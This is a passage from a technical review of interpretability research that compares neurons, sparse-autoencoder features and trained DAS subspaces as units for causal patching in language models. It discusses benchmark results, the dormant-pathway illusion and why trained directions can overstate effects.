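For each task, they took the k units with the highest scores, mean-ablated the other units of that kind, and measured faithfulness and completeness on held-out pairs. They repeated this for a range of k and for seven kinds of unit: MLP activations, plus both the raw coordinates and the SAE features of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. The SAEs were eight times as wide as the state, and their error terms could enter the circuit if they scored highly enough.

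With integrated gradients as the score, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at the same performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Using RelP, which replaces the slope with a linearised one, closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at each token position.

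The choice between patching MLP activations and MLP outputs can greatly change how large S must be. Suppose the base and source runs differ in just one neuron of a layer. If one patches activations, S needs only that neuron. But the neuron writes to the residual stream through an output vector with 4,096 coordinates, nearly all of them nonzero. If these coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution and a later layer reads along the same direction, one has to patch about 500 of them to get half of the neuron's effect, and about 1,800 to get 90%. Reproducing the effect of a few neurons can therefore require patching thousands of output coordinates, even though the layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates.

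Arora and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in the attribution scores. The scores of MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The choice also affected where the circuit appeared to be. The highest-scoring coordinates of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the network. Someone who used MLP outputs could have concluded that the model handles agreement mostly in its final layers.

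They repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the earlier work, and on Gemma-2-9B. MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did in the 2B model, and close in size to those of SAE features in both models. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 neurons but 500 features in Gemma-2-2B, so a hundredfold reduction would close the gap. The comparison is rough, since their 50,000 included coordinates from outside the MLP blocks, but it suggests that most of the features' advantage came from the weak baseline. Quadrupling the width of the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B did not significantly change the size of the feature circuits, so feature splitting did little harm, on this task at least.

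Because matched pairs are hard to construct for most real behaviour, Arora and colleagues also scored each unit on the original sentences alone, comparing its value with zero instead of its value in a source run. Neurons (MLP activations) again needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, including raw outputs, whether the final test replaced the remaining units with their averages or with zero.

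Whether neurons match SAE features exactly is less certain. The tie depends on RelP, which helped neurons a lot, helped features of the MLP outputs slightly, and didn't help features of the residual stream. RelP may be a better score for neurons than for features, in which case a better way of ranking features could put them ahead again. The averages also come from 40 test pairs for each of four templates, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

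The connections between the neurons are also much less sparse than the set of neurons itself. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the connections between them, and removed the weakest. The circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. So a short list of neurons can control the verb, but it doesn't give a circuit diagram that a person could follow.

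### What the selected neurons do

The neurons for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase support much the same account as the features did. After "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are in the middle layers and encode the number of the noun. One of them is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, the top neurons are in very late layers and encode the number of the verb. The neurons and features come from different models but show the same two stages, which makes it less likely that either set is an artifact of the basis used.

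The earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 high-scoring neurons by hand, based on their descriptions. They also manually excluded 12 neurons from all such circuits. The 23 fall into the same six groups that other researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs. Arora and colleagues call this match striking, but someone who knows the six groups and reads 257 descriptions is likely to find neurons that fit them. The other 234 neurons may do something the groups leave out.

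A follow-up test on one neuron has less of this weakness. The test multiplied the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in the dataset. On most of the questions, scaling this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The effect was specific, and it appeared on many questions besides the one used to find the neuron.

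### Controlling one variable without disturbing others

Units can be compared by more than circuit size. In the two-feature example, the feature's main advantage was that patching it changed nothing else. The second track of *MIB* tests for this more directly by measuring whether a set of units plays the role of one named variable.

*MIB* hypothesises that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter printed there. Suppose the correct answer is second in the base question and fourth in the source question, and the two questions use different letters for their choices. If S holds the position, patching S should make the model give the fourth letter in the base question. If S holds the answer letter, the model should give the letter of the correct answer in the source question. The score is the percentage of pairs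 on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

The benchmark patches the residual stream at a few chosen tokens, layer by layer. A trained mask picks which raw coordinates or SAE features belong to S. For comparison, *MIB* also patches the whole state and tests subspaces trained with DAS. These are the averages over layers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole state |
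|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 90 | 85 | 74 | 74 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 78 | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried digit in addition | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 69 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Country of a city | 54 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Language of a city | 60 | 57 | 48 | 48 |

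When scores were averaged across layers, raw coordinates scored higher than SAE features in 14 of 16 comparisons across these variables in Llama and Gemma-2. SAE features scored higher in one, and one was a tie. When only the best layer was used, raw coordinates scored higher in eleven comparisons and SAE features in four.

Raw coordinates can do this well, even though circuits built from residual stream coordinates were so large in the agreement experiments, because the score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask selects. A mask can include a thousand of them if that helps, and their side effects can cancel, as they did when both neurons were patched in the two-feature example. Patching a set of SAE features can't change whatever the dictionary left in the error term. So a change can take fewer features than coordinates to describe, even if patching those features produces it less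 accurately.

The mask may also have been harder to train for SAE features. An SAE dictionary has several times as many features as the state has coordinates, so its mask has more entries to learn, and the simple multiple-choice task has only about 100 examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps are at least as large on the science questions, which come from a set of about 5,000.

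The city variables come from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can separate related facts about the same thing. To evaluate a dictionary on this benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025) encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE, trains a mask that selects which feature weights to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. With a good set of features, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The Cause metric measures how often the intended attribute changes, the Isolation metric measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

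A patch that copies nothing leaves every attribute alone, so it scores 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolation. A patch that copies everything should score roughly the reverse. Both average about 50, so a method has to score well above that to show that it separates the attributes. In *MIB*'s version of the task, patching the whole state scores between 46 and 52. SAE features score between 48 and 52 on country and language in both models, and 64 on continent. Raw coordinates do little better, with scores from 50 to 64. DAS does best but still only scores 54 to 75, so no method in the comparison isolates these attributes cleanly. In *RAVEL*'s original experiments on Llama2-7B, the best results also came from a version of DAS, trained on several attributes together.

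*MIB* says in its summary that SAE features are no better than neurons, but it uses "neurons" to mean raw coordinates, and it didn't test MLP activations in this track. Its finding therefore doesn't confirm the result of Arora and colleagues, which is also unfavourable to SAEs but concerns different coordinates and a different measure of success.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Comparisons like these measure the model's output, but the original objection to neurons was that nobody could say what they meant. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this objection was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped popularise the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay divides each neuron into two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90%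 of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

On this account, most of the apparent mixtures are generalisations that observers failed to recognise. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline, which both images contain. Other neurons come to detect related inputs during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

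Cammarata admits that the 90% figure is imprecise, since it depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored and on what counts as a single meaning. In a 2023 project, Cammarata and others found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but that was an older model judged by a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from better tools or a more generous standard, not just from newer models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

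Counting by pole also matters for patching, because patching one neuron in S can make two changes. If the neuron is positive in the base run and negative in the source run, the patch removes one meaning and adds another. Labelling each pole separately doesn't let us attribute the effect to either change.

For patching, knowing what a neuron contributes to the output is more useful than knowing what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) studied these contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, but someone looking only at the inputs might call it a mixture of computing and religion, and the automated description of when the neuron is active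 doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this is typical, patching MLP activations should rarely disturb a second feature as it did in the two-feature example, at least for concepts that are visible in the output. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

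For facts, however, they found that making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An experimenter can therefore expect to understand each member of S but still need a large S.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

The size of S for one task is a separate question from how many neurons a model needs to process ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper also found that most neurons have a single role or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, though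 some combine several.

They tested their descriptions of neurons by prediction, a test that is harder to pass through generous labelling. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

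A reply published later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons the model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The reply also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

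These numbers are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues replaced the other neurons with their averages on similar sentences, which preserves everything those sentences have in common, and they measured only the preference for one verb form over another. The loss on ordinary text depends on every word the model might predict, and setting a neuron to zero also removes the part of its activation that stays constant across inputs. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between two verb forms when the other neurons still supply what the similar sentences share.

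### Where learned features still help

Neurons in the narrow sense exist only inside MLP blocks, so the residual stream and attention head outputs have no such natural coordinates. To patch part of either, an experimenter has to choose between arbitrary axes, a learned dictionary and a trained subspace. Results from *MIB* suggest that a dictionary isn't the most accurate of these for controlling a known variable. But DAS, which trains the subspace, requires a hypothesis about the variable, as does the mask that picks the coordinates. Training an SAE dictionary requires neither labels nor a hypothesis, so experimenters can use one to find candidate variables that nobody had thought to look for.

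Features may also be better for finding neurons that act together. Hindustan Times describes Nanda's concern that a neuron with an innocent meaning on its own could be part of something quite different when another neuron is also active. A list of single-neuron meanings wouldn't reveal this, but a dictionary feature that combines many neurons might, though only if training gave that combination its own direction. Arora and colleagues have a related problem, because their fuller circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping the neurons into clusters, which somebody would also have to choose.

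Marks and colleagues also showed that people can improve a model by choosing which features to ablate based on their meaning. They trained a classifier to predict professions from text, using data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. They then ablated the features that a human judged irrelevant to the task, such as those about gender. The classifier generalised better afterwards, even though the data contained no examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. This method only works if people can interpret the units and each unit is narrow enough to remove without damaging the rest. Ablating the neurons most implicated in the gender signal worked less well, but Marks and colleagues were using their broad definition of a neuron, so the comparison doesn't show how well ablating MLP activations would have worked.

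Neurons can now do some of the same work as learned features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons by both what activates them and what they write to the residual stream. Adding these neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new method for learning features be compared with MLP neurons, which takes little compute because the neurons need no training.

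## Experiments in which training chooses the subspace to patch

DAS did best overall in *MIB*'s tests, but it has an advantage in such tests because it is trained on the same outcome that they measure. Training on that outcome also makes its results harder to interpret, since it may find a patch that produces the right output through a mechanism the unpatched network never uses.

### How DAS works

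Distributed alignment search (DAS) can choose any subspace of a given size, whereas a trained mask can only choose from a fixed list of neurons or SAE features. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS as an alternative to brute-force search over hand-picked candidates.

Suppose we hypothesize that when GPT-2 small does the IOI task, it stores whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence.

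1. Choose a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k. One dimension may be enough for a variable with two values.
2. Build pairs of inputs and label each pair with the output that the hypothesis predicts. If the base input is "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the correct name comes second in the source input, the label is "John", the second name in the base.
3. Rotate both states with an orthogonal matrix, replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and rotate back. If the columns of P are the k rotated axes, the patched state is h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).
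4. Run the rest of the model and compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p(label), averaged over the pairs. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to lower this loss, and leave the model's own weights alone.
5. After training, patch new pairs and count how often the model's answer matches the label. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Training a full rotation takes a lot of compute, so *RAVEL* trains only the k vectors that make up P. For one direction in a state of 4,096 numbers, that means training 4,096 numbers instead of about 17 million. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns k, so the experimenter doesn't have to try different sizes by hand.

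The loss depends only on the model's output, so a direction can reach a low loss even if the model does not use that direction for the variable.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching a trained subspace can mislead. A patch along a direction works only if the two inputs differ along it and later layers respond to it. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, a causally disconnected one that varies between inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant one that could change the output but normally stays constant.

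Their example is a network with three neurons, A, B and C. The input x produces the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0×A + 2×B + 1×C, so the network simply returns x. C carries the signal, A is disconnected and B is dormant. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base run with C patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
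| Base run patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch gives the right output without changing C. The inputs differ by 4 in A, and the patch splits this difference equally between A and B, adding 2 to each. This gives B a value that no input could produce. Since B has a weight of 2, the 2 added to it contributes the missing 4 to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) at the last token. This MLP lies between the heads that write the position of the names into the residual stream and the name movers that use this information, but earlier work had found no significant role for it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. For comparison, they trained a second direction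 in the residual stream just after the same layer. They tested both directions on prompts with names, objects, places and a sentence template that they hadn't used in training.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
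| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference would make the two names equally likely on average. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the original answer, but patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction largely kept its effect in the same test, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Extending the MLP subspace to 100 dimensions gave a fall of 62%, which also depended on disconnected directions.

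They expect such directions to be common. Any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream receives the signal, so its activations differ between the inputs. Its output weights can also write in almost any direction. Both conditions can hold even if the MLP does nothing useful for the task. DAS found an even stronger direction when they gave the MLP random weights.

Another possible reading is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position but push the output in opposite directions. Patching the whole MLP would then change both, and their effects would cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule this out for a particular MLP, but they consider it unlikely in general because it would have to happen in every MLP that lies on such a path.

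### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons.

They first apply the test for an illusion to neuron C, which both sides accept as faithful. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching along only the first part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching along the full direction moves it to 5. C loses 80% of its effect, so by this test it looks like an illusion.

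This calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make C look even worse, but here it restores C's full effect. The test still can't identify the faithful direction in this network. With rescaling, the dormant-pathway direction also keeps its full effect, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as C. In a real MLP, the test has more information to use, because the output has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

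More broadly, they argue that differences between inputs need not avoid the disconnected dimensions, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. The labels also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the state of the three-neuron network can turn the supposedly illusory direction into the neuron that carries the signal, without changing the function the network computes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda accept this for the toy network, but they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, despite good evidence that different components do different jobs.

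Wu and colleagues also dispute the measurements. GPT-2 solves about 92% of these prompts, so they interpret an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. In their own work on a larger model, DAS reached about 85%. They add that the fall in logit difference can mislead, because lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the log odds without changing any answer. But the fall in GPT-2 is substantial, even if the top answer stays the same. The model starts from an average logit difference of about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

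In their IOI experiments, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 4% in its MLP activations, which agrees with earlier work on where the position signal arises. But when they trained a direction on a single attention head in the layer, accuracy was 0% for every head, including two that earlier work had identified as carrying the position. Those two together scored less than 20%. A component can evidently contribute to a variable without being able to switch the answer by itself, so the MLP patch may have had some effect despite its 4% accuracy.

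The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained a direction on one pair of facts and then measured its effect on the same pair, for example by changing the predicted location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that this only tests whether some direction can make the model return the source's answer. That such a direction exists is unsurprising and doesn't show how the model recalls facts. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem because it tested the direction on new names and a new template.

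### States the model never produces

In the three-neuron network, the patch sets B to 2, although B is 0 on every input. Grant and colleagues looked for similar departures from natural states in three kinds of intervention: Boundless DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two classes. They found measurable differences in all three.

Such a departure v does not undermine a claim about a later computation ψ if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every state h that the claim covers. For example, v may lie along directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero. Or later layers may depend only on the sign of a value, so an unusual value with the right sign makes no difference. The same departure can still matter for a claim about what happens inside ψ.

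Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case. A small network assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active, and otherwise to class B. One of these units is never active on natural inputs. When they added the average difference between the classes to two natural class B states, the network assigned both to class A. One of the two became class A only because it activated the normally silent unit, even though the patch looks successful.

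A patch can also look harmless because the experimenter tested it in too few contexts. In an extended version of the network, a strong enough context signal makes it output a third class. Natural states require a signal above 1.25, but the state that activated the silent unit requires only 0.75. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time.

To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tests, a version of the loss without the output term produced subspaces that worked better on classes left out of training. But patched states close to natural ones can still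 activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

### What happens without the restriction to rotations

DAS can only rotate a state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed in place of the rotation, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different internal states and that the network can produce every output from some state. Roughly, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It assigns each state the variable values that the algorithm requires, and after a swap it returns a state that produces the required answer.

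Their experiments confirm that this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve it. A high IIA therefore gives little information about a network unless one also limits which maps are allowed.

Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as the model's training progressed, so the complexity of the map carries some information. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, which avoids the theorem, but training the map can still inflate an effect, even with a single linear direction.

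### Why part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole

In several published DAS results, patching a small part of a state changes the output more than patching all of it. In the IOI results above, patching one direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens and how the training loss influences it.

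Let δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two states, and let g be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. As in attribution patching, the first-order effect of adding a vector v to the state is g·v, so whole-state patching has an effect of g·δ. A patch along a unit vector d adds only the part of δ that lies along d, which is (d·δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (g·d)(d·δ)

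If d₁, …, dₙ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole space, the parts of δ along them add up to δ. Their effects therefore add up to the whole effect:

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = g·δ

So a direction can exceed the whole only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

Suppose δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the output responds equally to both. The whole state has an effect of 1, and so does a patch along the first coordinate. The best direction lies halfway between δ and g, at 22.5° to each:

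| Patch | What it adds to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the best direction has an extra effect because it adds 0.354 to the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. Patching the perpendicular direction subtracts the same amount. The extra effect therefore comes from how the chosen axes divide δ, and doesn't mean the model has a separate mechanism opposing the answer. It also doesn't mean the best direction isolates the variable better, because the variable lies exactly along the first coordinate.

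If the angle between δ and g is θ, a direction at angle φ from δ towards g has an effect of |g||δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ). This is largest at φ = θ/2, and dividing by the whole effect gives

largest effect / whole effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when g and δ point the same way, 1.207 when they are 45° apart and 3.4 when they are 80° apart. At 90° the whole effect is zero, but the best direction still has an effect of ½|g||δ|. Here δ is disconnected and g is dormant, so the dormant-pathway illusion is the 90° end of a continuous range.

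With many pairs, the average effect of a direction d is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(gδᵀ + δgᵀ). The largest average effect any single direction can have is M's largest eigenvalue, and the average effect of patching the whole state is M's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. One can therefore estimate the largest effect from gradients and state differences before training anything.

The loss then determines where in the available range the trained direction ends up. Suppose the source run gives its own answer a probability of 80%. A patch that reproduces this has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22, while one that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore favours a direction with a stronger effect than the source input has. A squared-error loss against the source run's output does not, because it penalises any deviation from that output.

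### Tests at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the residual stream of the last token after the final layer. The output depends on nothing else, so patching this whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this the total effect, T. They trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Across 90 tasks, 1,168 combinations of task and model had a clear total effect and enough test pairs.

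With cross-entropy, the trained direction exceeded T in 1,103 of these combinations, and each model's median was between 1.64T and 3.00T. With squared error and the same starting directions, the median result was within 3.0% of T. Since only the loss differed, this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess.

The theory also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle between the average state change and the gradient was 79.7°, and at that angle the largest possible effect is about 3.3T. Predictions from each task's own angle were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect a search found. These figures leave out Gemma-2, which limits its final logits with a non-linear function, so the first-order theory describes it less accurately.

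Cross-entropy didn't always overshoot. In some tasks the base answer already had a probability below 1%, so pushing it lower barely reduced the loss, and the direction ended up well below the possible maximum. On IOI with twenty names, no single direction could exceed T, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions did.

Another possible explanation is that the source input also changes a second property that works against the answer. Patching the whole state would transfer this property, while patching only a well-chosen direction would leave it out. Six of the agreement tasks changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess stayed about the same, with medians of 1.20T to 2.14T. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

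### Why held-out pairs do not remove the excess

Testing on held-out pairs corrects the bias from choosing units by noisy measurements, but it doesn't remove the excess effect of a trained direction, because that excess isn't a measurement error. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the best direction changes the output by 1.207 on every pair with the same δ and g, including new ones. More training data would only help DAS find that direction more accurately.

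The measurements agree with this. On sentence templates that DAS hadn't seen, the cross-entropy direction exceeded T in all 13 combinations for IOI with two names. On *RAVEL*'s test prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 combinations where a larger effect was possible. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, because the relation between δ and g had changed. Held-out pairs are still needed because DAS can also overfit, but they can't show whether the network itself produces the effect.

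### Tests inside the network

At earlier layers, the output can depend on several positions, so patching one of them may not produce the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of patching the whole state at each site, meaning one region of the sentence at one layer. In six models with up to a billion parameters, the inputs produced different states at 18,221 sites. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, or 90%. The median difference at those sites was 0.14T.

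Because a site might matter only in combination with another, they also measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other region, and used the larger result. The DAS effect still exceeded this result at 15,998 sites. Even by this measure, 4,630 sites had no significant positive effect, but DAS produced one at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

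DAS sometimes had a much larger effect than whole-state patching. In a movie review that ends in "I cherished it", patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.09T, while DAS had an effect of 0.86T. Most of the difference came from attention. Attention depends exponentially on the scores, so if a head gives a position 1% of its attention, that position's score must rise by about 4.6 to reach 50%. Training can find a direction in which the patch raises the score, even if the actual difference between the inputs barely affects it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base values, the DAS effect at the verb fell to 0.09T. Across all sites, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

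The loss mattered here too. When a squared-error loss had the total effect as its target, the trained effect exceeded the whole-state effect at most sites, by a median of 0.09T. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the trained effect came close to it. Training will usually reach its target if some direction can, so the experimenter can largely decide how big a trained effect will be, and its size isn't a measurement of the network.

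A comparison without any training supports the same conclusion. Summed over the sites outside the IOI tasks, patching along the average difference between the two classes' states had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect, and patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times.

The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the last state. It only partly predicted which sites would have the largest excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly because of attention. The comparison with whole-state patching uses effects measured by running the patched model, so it doesn't rely on the theory.

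### What this does to CausalGym's ranking

The CausalGym benchmark (Arora et al., 2024) ranks seven methods of finding a direction by how far each method's patch shifts the log odds between two answers on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS scored highest, typically two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS scored higher than whole-state patching because it found more relevant places in the network. They rebuilt the results for six models and compared the two methods at the sites where DAS did best. The amount by which DAS exceeded whole-state patching at those sites accounted for the entire gap between their scores. The ranking therefore shows that DAS is best at producing large effects, but its lead over whole-state patching isn't evidence that it locates variables better.

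They also found an error in the released code that swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting it raised probes and differences of means nearly to the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, so the error had caused some of the simpler methods' apparent weakness. DAS stayed above whole-state patching on all 19. CausalGym's account of how one model processes words like "ever", which need a negative word such as "no" before them, still held when they compared it with whole-state patching.

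In a 2024 paper on sentiment, Tigges and others reported that patching one DAS direction at every position of a layer recovered 109.8% of the logit difference. Patching the whole state there recovers exactly 100%. A repeat of the experiment gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so patching the direction may not recover more than patching the whole state.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If whole-state patching already switches every answer, patching a direction with three times the effect also scores 100%. Two methods with the same IIA can therefore differ greatly in how much of their effect the network itself would produce.

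### A check for trained directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region, and take the larger effect. Give a confidence interval.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
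3. If the trained direction has an effect but the reference isn't clearly above zero, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

The check would catch the IOI direction in the MLP, where patching the direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation has an effect of −8%. But it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the direction that combines A and B has the same effect as the whole state, so it passes with a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't show that the direction is the right one. Conversely, the residual stream direction has a ratio of 1.14, although Makelov, Lange and Nanda had several reasons to think it was faithful. When the ratio is above 1, one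 should discount the excess.

Cancellation is harder to deal with. If a site contains two variables with opposite effects, patching the whole state may have no effect even though patching a direction that captures only one of them has a clear effect. Under step 3, the researcher would not treat this as evidence that the network uses the site, even though it does. The step is still reasonable for trained directions, because training can find such an effect whenever δ and g point in sufficiently different directions. To argue for real cancellation, a researcher would need other evidence, such as earlier components that write each variable separately.

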